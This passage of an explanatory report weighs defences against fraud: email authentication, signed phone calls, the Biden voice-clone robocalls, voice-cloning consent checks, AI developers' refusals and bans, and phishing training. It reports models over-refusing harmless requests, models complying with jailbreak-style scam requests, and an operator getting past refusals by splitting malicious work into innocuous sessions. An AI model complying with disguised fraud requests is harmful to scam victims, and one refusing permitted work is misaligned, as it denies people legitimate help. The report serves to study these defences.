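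Microsoft followed with similar requirements for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services. According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, they took effect on 5 May 2025, with noncompliant mail sent to the junk folder at first and possibly rejected later. In November 2025 Gmail stepped up enforcement, which now includes temporary and permanent rejections. By the time DMARC reached the internet standards track on 20 May 2026, companies with large mailing lists had little choice but to use it.

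Much of the mail that businesses receive falls outside the rules. Google applies them only to personal accounts, and Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025) includes a company reply explaining that business mail follows complex routes that can break DMARC. If the building firm in the earlier example uses either company's business service, the bulk-sender rules don't protect its accounts clerk. A forged invoice would also fall far below the rules' threshold of 5,000 messages a day.

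### What a fall in unauthenticated mail measures

According to Valimail, the results Google gave *Forbes* in October 2024 were a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following recommended security practices. If the first two figures describe the same mail over the same period, roughly 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

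These figures measure compliance, so they can improve without any reduction in fraud. When a legitimate shop starts signing its newsletter, the number of unauthenticated messages falls by the size of its mailing list. A criminal who sets up authentication for their own domain also drops out of the count and can keep sending the same scam. The increase in compliant bulk senders suggests that newsletters and receipts account for a good part of the fall, but Google didn't publish a split between legitimate and malicious mail.

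Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day in 2023, according to Kumaran, so the year's reduction of 265 billion equals less than eighteen days of ordinary blocking. The rules still have a plausible benefit, because once nearly all legitimate bulk mail carries a signature, a filter can treat an unsigned mass mailing with much more suspicion and make fewer mistakes. Google reports having blocked billions of malicious messages "with higher precision" after its earlier rule.

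Better evidence of an effect on fraud would compare phishing before and after. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* covers a report in which the share of phishing emails accepted in the United States fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2%. The report credits strict national mandates, but the American mandate covers federal agencies and dates from 2017, so it can't easily explain a drop that began six years later. The bulk-sender rules fit the timing better, and improvements in filtering might too.

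Phishing overall has continued. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) from APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counts 425,808 attacks in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023. That total doesn't show how many attacks relied on a forged domain, or how many there would have been without the rules.

Many companies also did only the minimum, publishing a DMARC record without a policy of "quarantine" or "reject". Valimail (2026) found that 78% of the domains it studied had a record, but only 42% had either policy. BetaNews reports much lower adoption among top domains, with 52.2% lacking any record and under 8% using the strictest policy. The figures probably differ because the reports cover different domains and may not both count "quarantine" as protection. Both come from firms or trade coverage with an interest in selling DMARC services, but they agree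 that many domains with a record remain open to forgery.

Attackers exploit domains that don't enforce DMARC. DMARC Report's *Post-Breach Autopsy* describes an official advisory about Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group that targets think tanks and universities. The group sent forged emails in the name of domains with no DMARC record or a policy of "none", and the messages reached inboxes looking genuine. Publishing a policy of "quarantine" or "reject" would have been a cheap and fairly effective defence for those domains.

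Strict enforcement can also block legitimate mail. One sender commented on Microsoft's announcement that Outlook had been blocking their mail since the previous Monday, even though it passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and called the problem business-critical. Another user blamed misalignment, though a message can't pass DMARC without alignment.

DMARC failures are common. Cloudflare, which runs a large email security service, found that nearly 46% of 450 million emails failed DMARC, according to DMARCPulse's *Why 46% of All Emails Fail DMARC*. DMARCPulse attributes much of this to legitimate senders with faulty settings. If even a tenth of the emails that failed were legitimate, rejecting them all would have lost about 20 million wanted emails.

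### Phishing that passes every check

The criminal who wrote to the building firm had registered a domain one letter away from the timber supplier's. The criminal can publish an SPF list for that domain, sign its email with a DKIM key and set a DMARC policy of "reject". The email then passes every check because it does come from the domain in its From line. Herr and Levine state that DMARC does not cover similar-looking domains, or the display name that many phones show in place of the full address. A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the message, but not whether the owner is honest.

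A hijacked account is even harder to spot because the domain is genuine. If a criminal had broken into the timber supplier's real mailbox, the clerk would have found nothing wrong with the address. Darktrace's *Out of Character* describes phishing emails sent from the accounts of organisations the recipients already dealt with, under dull subject lines such as "Proposal Document". The emails passed SPF, and in some cases DKIM and DMARC, and Microsoft's filter rated them as unlikely to be spam.

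Attackers can also rent machines on highly reputable networks. Over a third of the phishing that Luo and colleagues studied came from such networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, which mostly carry legitimate mail. Blocking them would stop far more good mail than bad.

The measured share of phishing emails that pass DMARC has risen steeply. It was 10.4% in the January 2020 data from Luo and colleagues. Darktrace, another email security company, reported 62%, as covered in Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024), and 70% in the following year's data (Darktrace, 2026).

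| Sample of phishing emails | Period | Passed DMARC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 218,079 delivered to Barracuda's customers | January 2020 | 10.4% |
| 17.8 million analysed by Darktrace | Published August 2024 | 62% |
| 32 million detected by Darktrace | 2025 | 70% |

The jump between the first two rows is hard to interpret. The companies have different customers and detect phishing in different ways, and Barracuda's sample contains only emails with links. A higher pass rate can also be a sign that DMARC works. Suppose 50 of 100 phishing emails forge a real domain and fail DMARC, while the other 50 pass. If providers start refusing 40 of the forgeries before anyone counts them, 50 of the remaining 60 emails pass. The pass rate rises from 50% to 83%, although recipients are getting less phishing.

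A DMARC pass is weak evidence that a message is safe. In January 2020, mail not classed as phishing was almost three times as likely to pass as phishing was, so the result carried some information. If phishing now passes 70% of the time, legitimate mail can be at most about 1.4 times as likely to pass, even if all of it does. A failure may still be informative, but only if legitimate senders rarely fail, and Cloudflare's figure suggests that many still do.

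Newly registered lookalike domains seem to be a small part of the problem. Darktrace counted 1.6 million phishing emails from domains created for malicious use, about 5% of its 2025 total. Even if all of those emails passed DMARC, they would make up only about 7% of the phishing that did. The rest could have come from hijacked accounts, legitimate mailing services or domains that criminals had registered well in advance.

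Authentication is therefore more useful as a foundation for other defences than as a test of whether a message is safe. When a domain is hard to forge, its reputation reflects the behaviour of whoever controls it, and a filter can react when that behaviour changes. Luo and colleagues tested a related idea by continuously tracking how much phishing came from each network. Over four and a half months in Barracuda's live service, their detector found 3 to 5% more attacks than the existing classifiers had caught. The gain is modest, but the existing classifiers were already catching the easier attacks.

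### How phone companies sign a call

Caller ID had the same weakness as the From line, since a caller with the right equipment could display any number. The United States addresses this with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for signing calls. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, explains the process in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024). The company that puts a call onto the network attaches an encrypted record of what it knows about the caller and signs it with a digital certificate. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature and can use the result, along with other information, to block the call or label it as suspicious.

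Congress and the FCC required phone companies to adopt the system on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, with some exceptions. The signing company gives each call one of three ratings, called attestation levels:

| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
| --- | --- |
| A, full | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number shown |
| B, partial | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number |
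| C, gateway | It has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad |

With email, the domain owner publishes the list of approved servers and the public key that receivers check. With a signed phone call, a phone company vouches for its own paying customer. If the company is careless, its signature makes a false number look more trustworthy than it would unsigned.

### The cloned voice of Joe Biden

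On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to potential voters in the state. An AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice dismissed a supposed Republican scheme as "a bunch of malarkey" and told voters to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden and had nothing to do with the calls, according to CyberScoop and the FCC.

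Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. He hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of Life Corporation. Life Corporation passed the calls to a phone company called Lingo Telecom, which put 3,978 of them onto the public network and signed every one at level A.

The FCC's *Order* (2024) settling the case explains how that happened. Lingo normally gave level A to calls from numbers it had assigned. It also gave an A to certain customers' calls from other carriers' numbers, provided those customers certified that they had identified their own customers and verified the numbers. Life Corporation had signed such a certification and had been a customer for 16 years. Lingo relied on that certification and history, and did nothing more to check whether the caller had the right to use Sullivan's number.

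On those facts, level B would have been the natural rating, because Lingo knew its customer but hadn't verified the number. The FCC concluded that the false A made other companies less likely to block or flag the calls. That is reasonable, but a correct B might not have kept many voters from hearing the message. A B doesn't prove fraud, because many honest businesses call from numbers that another carrier assigned.

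The signing system and the phone companies' records were more useful afterwards. An industry group that traces illegal calls from carrier to carrier answered an FCC subpoena on 31 January, ten days after the calls, and helped identify Lingo as the originating company. Lingo named Life Corporation, and on 6 February the FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter. RCR Wireless' *FCC settles with voice provider over political deepfake robocalls* recounts that Kramer later admitted his role to NBC News and said he had wanted to prompt stricter regulation. Investigators traced these calls through American companies that had to answer subpoenas. A call from a scam centre abroad would typically arrive with a C, and investigators might be unable to trace it past the border.

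Pindrop, an audio security company, analysed the recording and concluded that the voice had probably come from software made by ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. The press reported within the same week that ElevenLabs had then suspended the account responsible. A New Orleans magician later said he had made the recording for Kramer. An FCC commissioner said the fake had required an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150.

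### Penalties and an acquittal

The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million and settled for $1 million, or about $250 for each call it had signed. A phone company earns far less than that on a robocall, so the penalty gives other companies a reason to check. Lingo also accepted a compliance plan. Under the plan, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024), Lingo may give level A only to calls from numbers it supplied itself, must confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records, and can carry traffic only from companies with strong safeguards against robocalls.

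The plan hurts some honest callers. A clinic that keeps its old number from another carrier can no longer get an A rating through Lingo, even if it proves the number is its own. The FCC accepted this drawback for a company that had vouched for callers it didn't know, but applying the same rule to every carrier would lower the ratings of many legitimate calls.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. New Hampshire separately charged him with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M*. His defence argued that the state's voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary, which the national party had not sanctioned, amounted to a straw poll. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all charges, leaving civil penalties as the main punishment. The verdict depended partly on the primary's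 unusual status, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a cloned voice in an ordinary election.

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which generally requires a caller to have the recipient's consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice. The New Hampshire message was a recording, so the law already applied to it. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold a live conversation, whose operators might otherwise have argued that nothing was prerecorded. It gives regulators and state attorneys general a clearer case against the people responsible, if they can find them.

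### Robocalls since signing began

Evidence on the wider effect of signed calls is mixed. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024, including pharmacy reminders and other calls that people want. But complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half over the same years, perhaps partly because people stopped answering unknown numbers or reporting unwanted calls. Phone companies also adopted better blocking in that period, so neither trend isolates the effect of STIR/SHAKEN.

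Call signing cannot stop some frauds. In a family emergency scam, a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild who needs bail money. The caller can use a prepaid phone with a genuine number, and the call may deserve an A attestation. The signature shows the grandmother's phone company only that the caller is entitled to use that number. She will probably assume the unfamiliar number belongs to a borrowed phone, especially if the caller says the police have taken the grandchild's own.

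### Asking whose voice it is

Voice-cloning companies could check earlier, when a customer uploads a recording, that the speaker has agreed to be cloned. In 2025 Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, tried to clone voices with six companies' products. With four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, the testers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio, and at most had to tick a box saying they had the right to. Descript and Resemble AI had stronger checks. Descript, for instance, required a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement.

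A tick box would not have stopped the magician who worked for Kramer, whereas he could not have got Biden to read a consent statement. Most scammers could not get one from the grandchild whose voice they want to copy, either. But a criminal might fake the statement with another cloning tool unless the company checks for cloned audio or asks for a fresh phrase each time.

ElevenLabs responded to the 2024 elections by blocking clones of some leading candidates' voices. A company can keep such a list for a few hundred politicians without troubling many customers, but it can't list every private person. Requiring a spoken check before cloning would protect private people too, but some legitimate users would need help to pass it, such as those who have lost the ability to speak and want to rebuild their voice from old recordings.

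Consent checks also work only at companies that run them, and a user who runs an open-weight voice model at home can skip them. A criminal who needs one convincing voice has to find only one service without a check, or download one model. Four of the six commercial products that Consumer Reports tried in 2025 would have sufficed.

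## Refusals and account bans by AI developers

A company whose model writes text can't ask for a consent statement, because nobody owns the style of a polite email about an invoice. It has to rely on refusals, which are usually based on one request or conversation, and on account bans, which can draw on everything the account has done.

### Why a model can't recognise most phishing

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails because it is never given the part that makes them malicious. A phishing email might remind an employee of a project deadline and ask them to open an attachment, as many genuine emails do. The harm lies in the attachment, or in the web page behind a link, and the criminal has no reason to give either to the model. To refuse all phishing, a model would have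 to refuse to write emails at all, which would shut out marketers and many others.

They applied the same reasoning to propaganda. Even a model that refused to write anything false would summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could then add a misleading framing. They cited research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

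They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and blacklists of malicious links. They made exceptions for content that is a problem however it is used, such as sexual images of children or memorised copyrighted text. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that nothing available to the model shows whether the person consented. They added that a developer can still reasonably refuse to make any nude images, because that restricts legitimate users much less than refusing to write any emails would. Their argument therefore depends on how much harm mistakes do, as well as on what information is available to the model.

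Email scanners can also miss a fraud that needs no link or attachment, such as the fake notice from the timber supplier. The clerk or the bank then has to stop it.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He argued that choosing between them takes careful judgement and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor already concede part of this in their exceptions, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. For fraud, the disagreement is over how often a criminal's request reveals the crime.

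### Six models and 240 requests

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) asked six models for scam messages aimed at older people. Each model received 40 requests. Ten were direct, ten gave a respectable-sounding reason, ten left out any criminal purpose, and ten claimed that the model's safeguards were off. A separate model classified the replies, counting any usable phishing content as a failure even if it came with a disclaimer.

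OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 complied least often. The models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta each complied with at least 70% of requests in at least one category. Each category had ten requests, so when the measured rate is 70%, the true rate could be from about 40% to 90%. But several models complied with nearly every request in certain categories, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between developers.

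All six models received the same requests, so the differences must come from how the developers built and trained them. That supports O'Keefe, because a model can recognise at least some requests for fraud. The requests with no stated criminal purpose fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better, because an honest user could have asked for some of the same messages. The researchers counted compliance with those requests as a failure too.

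A criminal can also try again after a refusal, and can send one good email to thousands of people. If a model refused nine requests in ten and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one email. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse similar ones. Still, Heiding and Lermen also obtained usable emails from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

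### Twelve clicks

The researchers then sent 268 of these AI-written emails, one to three per person, to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link. The paper calls them "compromised", but the link led straight to a page explaining the study, so the study couldn't show how many would have entered a password or paid. With so few volunteers, the result is consistent with a true click rate from about 6% to 18%.

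| Developer of the model | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| xAI | 83 | 3 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |

(The rows add up to 269 emails, one more than the paper's total.)

The study doesn't establish that Meta's models write the best phishing, because zero clicks from 33 emails is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and the emails came from different templates. It also had no human-written phishing for comparison, so it can't show how much AI added. Heiding and Lermen think their click rate may be too low, because the volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails and received several within a few days. One of those who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment.

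Newer models still vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates from 59.7% to 98.4% on public sets of such requests. Those sets are not specific to fraud, so the rates for fraud could be quite different.

### What scammers ask for

Most of what scammers ask AI models for looks innocent. OpenAI found in October 2025 that most of their interactions with ChatGPT were relatively simple tasks such as translation. The same was true of a job scam described by OpenAI (2025), in which a network probably based in Cambodia offered people high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. It wrote its recruitment messages in languages including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes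 scammers who posed as hiring managers, mainly in Eastern Europe, and asked Claude to make their English sound like a native speaker's, a request that a real recruiter working in a second language might also make.

Other requests are much easier to recognise. OpenAI reported that in a 2026 case, scammers posing as lawyers used ChatGPT to make a fake New York bar membership card and fake attorney registration records. A model can detect that it is producing an official credential without a link to examine. Refusing such requests would inconvenience a few film-makers and teachers, but that seems acceptable. O'Keefe's position is strong for requests like these, although ChatGPT did produce the card.

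Some criminals hardly hide what they are doing. In the Indonesian dating scam described earlier, one worker asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. The network also had the model write daily reports estimating how much money to take from each target in the final "kill".

More careful criminals can split a job into harmless-looking parts, which give a model little reason to refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build fake login pages and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into smaller sessions, many of which looked like ordinary web development.

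### How developers find scam accounts

Reviewing an account's whole history can reconnect those pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this much easier than judging each request separately, because an account may have made hundreds of requests. Investigators can also wait until an attack appears in the real world and use it as evidence of the user's intent. Waiting for more evidence reduces the base-rate problem described in the first section.

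Detection usually starts with software. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that look for signs of harm, to check users' requests and Claude's responses before or after delivery. Other tools summarise large numbers of conversations so investigators can spot patterns without reading every one. Some clues come from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

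OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a tip from WhatsApp. The company traced a network of accounts very likely based in Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet. The people behind the accounts ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated police. They translated conversations with targets, drew a fake cryptocurrency trading screen, and forged passports and legal notices. They told targets to pay to unlock winnings or settle invented fines, then send a screenshot as proof.

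The same network used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, so some of the people typing the requests may have been victims of trafficking. A request for a picture of a trading screen or for help with a love letter can be innocent, but a network of accounts that produces both, along with police notices and a ledger of fines, is much harder to explain innocently. OpenAI banned the accounts, passed information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the users to return.

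The fake lawyers with the bar card targeted people who had already lost money to scammers. They invented at least six law firms, impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's complaint centre, and claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the victim's money, then demanded deposits or a 15% "service fee" in advance. Translation was again their most common use of ChatGPT.

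OpenAI's investigators compared the accounts' output with information online. They found no sign that the firms held state bar licences, some of the firms' addresses didn't seem to exist, and the same "attorney" sometimes worked for several of them. The FBI and at least one impersonated firm also issued public warnings. A model asked to translate one message into American English would have had none of this evidence.

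### What the threat reports leave out

These reports are good evidence of how some criminals use AI, but they aren't a representative sample of all misuse. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found. Its earlier report, Anthropic (2025), covers a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and services that create synthetic identities. Such a collection is less likely to include someone who only wants a scam email translated, even though translation is the use OpenAI saw most.

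The reports also provide little reliable evidence of harm. In both of the OpenAI cases above, the estimates of victims or losses come mainly from what the scammers typed. The Poipet network may have interacted with hundreds of targets, and its users mentioned individuals losing thousands of dollars. OpenAI couldn't verify those losses, and scam workers may exaggerate to impress their bosses.

A count of bans doesn't show what share of malicious accounts a developer catches. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) covers an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, which found that 67.3% had used AI to write malware. The analysis is useful for understanding attackers' methods, but without knowing how many malicious accounts escaped detection, we can't tell whether 832 is most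 of them or a small fraction. The figure also covers cyberattacks rather than fraud.

After the McColo shutdown, email providers could count the spam that stopped arriving and see it return. Outsiders have no comparable measure for AI bans, because a scam message doesn't identify the model that wrote it. To estimate a ban's benefit, researchers would need to know what the banned users did next and whether their targets lost less money.

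### What a ban adds to an attacker's costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, calculated how much bans might cost a propagandist. Workers can write social media posts by hand or review drafts from a language model. The model may belong to a company that monitors its use, or it may be open-weight. Leaving aside set-up costs, the cost of one usable post is:

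By hand: w / L

Monitored model: (w / (αL) + IC + Pλ) / p₁

Open-weight model: (w / (αL) + IC) / p₂

The hourly wage is w, and a worker writes L posts an hour. Reviewing a draft is α times as fast as writing a post, and IC is the cost of running the model once. For each draft, λ is the probability that the company detects the operation and closes the account. The propagandist then loses P, the working time it takes to get back in. The share of usable drafts is p₁ for the monitored model and p₂ for the open one.

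Musser based wages and output on reporting about Russian operations and assumed that getting round a ban takes half an hour to two hours. The table applies the formulas to the midpoints of those ranges, assuming that three-quarters of the monitored model's drafts are usable.

| How the propagandist produces posts | Cost per usable post |
| --- | --- |
| By hand | 36 cents |
| Monitored model, never detected | 9.4 cents |
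| Monitored model, detected once per 1,000 drafts | 10.3 cents |
| Monitored model, detected once per 100 drafts | 18.6 cents |
| Monitored model, detected three times per 100 drafts | 36.8 cents |
| Open-weight model, 90% as reliable | 10.5 cents |

If the monitored model were the only one available, frequent bans could remove a propagandist's reason to use AI. Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 combinations of inputs and found that a company would need at least a 4% chance of detecting misuse per draft to make the propagandist return to writing by hand. The 95% interval is 0.9% to 12%.

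An open-weight alternative limits how much monitoring can add to a propagandist's costs. In the table, the propagandist switches to it soon after the detection rate passes one in 1,000 drafts, and after that, catching more drafts adds nothing to the cost. Musser estimated that if the open model were 90% as reliable, and both models produced usable drafts more than half the time, monitoring could add at most $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, or 2.5 cents a post.

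The paper's sensitivity analysis gives a maximum of $740,000 for a slightly worse open model (with an interval from $44,000 to $3.0 million), which is more than the formula yields with average inputs. But $740,000 is only about a quarter of the $3 million that a reliable, unmonitored model would save over the same campaign.

A few cents of added cost would matter even less to a scammer. In the first section's hypothetical spear-phishing example, doubling the ten-cent cost of each AI-written email would still leave an average profit of $3.

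Musser's formula probably understates how much a ban hurts a scammer when companies share information. It counts the time the scammer needs to regain access to the AI service, but a tip to a messaging company could also cut off conversations with people who were about to pay. After WhatsApp banned one network's fake investment groups, OpenAI saw the scammers try to explain the disruption by generating messages that blamed false reports by a competitor.

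### Moving to a model nobody monitors

By late 2026, a criminal who switched to an open-weight model lost little capability. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

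Fraud rarely needs a highly capable model. Much of the work in OpenAI's cases was translation and writing short, friendly messages, which older models could already do. In the Heiding and Lermen study, emails from Meta's models drew eight of the twelve clicks, and the Meta model in the study's refusal test was open-weight. A scam centre that downloaded such a model in 2025 can keep using it, whatever the developer does later.

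A large operation can soon recover the cost of setting up a private model. Musser considered a propagandist who spends $600 adapting an open-weight model until it is as good as a monitored one, on which each draft has a 0.1% chance of being detected. The private model becomes cheaper after roughly 130,000 outputs. A scam centre running 500 conversations, each needing 20 messages a day, would reach that number in 13 days.

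A ban may also come too late. Anthropic closed the account of a user who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban interrupted the design work, but the finished platform ran on local models and kept working. A scam chatbot built the same way would also keep working after a ban. In another Anthropic case, attackers spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim. Cutting off a stolen key stops the attacker, but it also interrupts service for the company that owns the key.

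Yet many scammers still use ChatGPT, where investigators can find them. Musser suggested that propagandists may choose an easy tool even when another would be cheaper, and that a refusal or quick ban might lead some of them to give up on AI altogether. The same could be true of scam workers with little technical skill. This is probably the strongest argument for refusals and bans, but there is no good estimate of how many people give up.

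### Marketers, security trainers and worried recipients

Marketers, like phishers, often want a short email with some urgency and a link that people will click. Security trainers' requests are even harder to distinguish from criminals' requests, because trainers need convincing fake phishing emails to test a company's staff. If a model refuses, both trainers and criminals can write the email by hand or use an open-weight model, so a strict rule against such emails may inconvenience both about equally.

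Caution can lead models to refuse harmless requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the harmless biology requests in the standard test, while DeepSeek R1 refused no requests, harmless or otherwise. Developers are especially wary of biology, so marketers are almost certainly refused much less often. Wording can also matter a great deal. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the biology requests under one framing and 86.7% under another.

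Refusal rates on broader sets of harmless requests depend heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on the older XSTest set, but 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set designed to be harder. It also separates refusals written by the model from blocks by the filters around it. On another difficult set of harmless requests, the filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. If a trainer explains the purpose of a fake phishing email, the model may agree to write it, but the filter may still block the request.

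Account review could treat trainers more fairly, since a developer can check that a training company exists and look at its other work. But a mistaken ban does more damage than a mistaken refusal, because the user may lose saved work and a tool the business relies on. The published case studies don't show how often developers ban honest customers.

A filter that reacted only to the wording of a scam could also refuse people who paste a suspicious message into a chatbot to ask whether it is a scam, just as they are deciding whether to pay. Going by the OpenAI estimate mentioned earlier, people may use ChatGPT more often to check for scams than to carry them out.

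## Training employees to recognise phishing

If the AI developer and the email filter both fail to stop a deceptive email, the person reading it may still recognise the deception. Many employers train their staff to do so, partly because laws and industry standards require or encourage it. Controlled experiments in real workplaces have found that the usual kinds of training have little effect.

An annual awareness course is typically a set of online videos and quizzes that every employee must complete. In embedded training, the employer sends employees a simulated phishing email without warning, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the test and points out the warning signs. Employees who don't click get no lesson. The theory is that people learn best just after making a mistake.

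### Early results from volunteers

Embedded training grew out of laboratory work at Carnegie Mellon University. Kumaraguru, Rhee and colleagues found in *Protecting People from Phishing* (2007) that it worked better than standard security notices. In a later experiment, covered by Dr. Dobb's, three groups of 14 volunteers role-played handling an inbox of phishing, spam and legitimate email. The team put its advice into short cartoons and reported in Scientific American that people who read them after falling for a test email were much less likely to fall for later ones.

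Laboratory volunteers have set aside time to read a lesson, but an employee who clicks a test email is usually busy with something else. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory wrote on a slide that people can learn from training materials "if only we could get them to read them!" On the same slide, they noted that trained people spotted more phishing sites but also wrongly suspected more legitimate ones.

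Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues objected in *Going Spear Phishing* (2014) that the volunteers in earlier studies were often students imagining what they would do with an email. They ran a randomised experiment on real employees and found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff over three rounds of test emails.

Many studies also measure what people know instead of what they do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on End-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found a medium-to-large benefit overall. But according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 48 of the studies measured outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes or intentions, while 33 measured behaviour, some of them through self-reports. The researchers concluded that changes in behaviour "can only be observed minimally"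 (quoted by Cybersecurity Dive).

### Nearly 20,000 hospital employees

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment. It covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, who received one simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023.

The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. The other groups each got a different lesson:

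- a page of general tips
- a general question-and-answer exercise
- a page of tips about the email the person had just clicked
- a question-and-answer exercise about that email

The hospital sent ten different emails in different orders to different subgroups, so the researchers could separate the effect of a lesson from the effect of an email's difficulty. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked for seven of the emails, with the average for all ten in the last row.

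| Subject of the email | No lesson | Average of the four lesson groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Docusign document | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| All ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

Before rounding, the average difference is 1.7 percentage points. Ho and colleagues found that training reduced the odds of a click by 9.5% (95% interval 5% to 14%) after adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures. The benefit is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

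The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Across all groups, the click rate ranged from 1.8% for the Outlook password email to 30.8% for the one about vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June would see its click rate fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. Comparing click rates before and after training is therefore close to useless unless an untrained group receives the same emails.

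The annual course showed no benefit. Employees who had just taken it clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier or were overdue. Because everyone had to take the course, there was no untrained group to compare them with, so a benefit that never faded would have gone undetected. But earlier studies found that scores on security quizzes fall back to their pre-training level within about five months, so a permanent benefit seems unlikely.

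About 10% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing email in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then fell for the last one. This is a problem for embedded training, which is based on the assumption that the people who click are the ones who need teaching. In a typical month it offered a lesson to only about a tenth of the staff, although most of the others would eventually click.

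The experiment took place at only one organisation. It counted clicks, so it doesn't show how many people would have gone on to enter a password. The error page may also have made some people in the control group suspicious, which would make training look slightly less useful than it is.

### Ten seconds with the lesson

Most people who clicked barely looked at the lesson. Over half of the visits ended within 10 seconds. Depending on the lesson, people closed the page at once in 37% to 51% of visits, though some of these may be visits that the software failed to time. People completed only 24% of the lessons. They didn't seem to be tired of the training, because they completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones.

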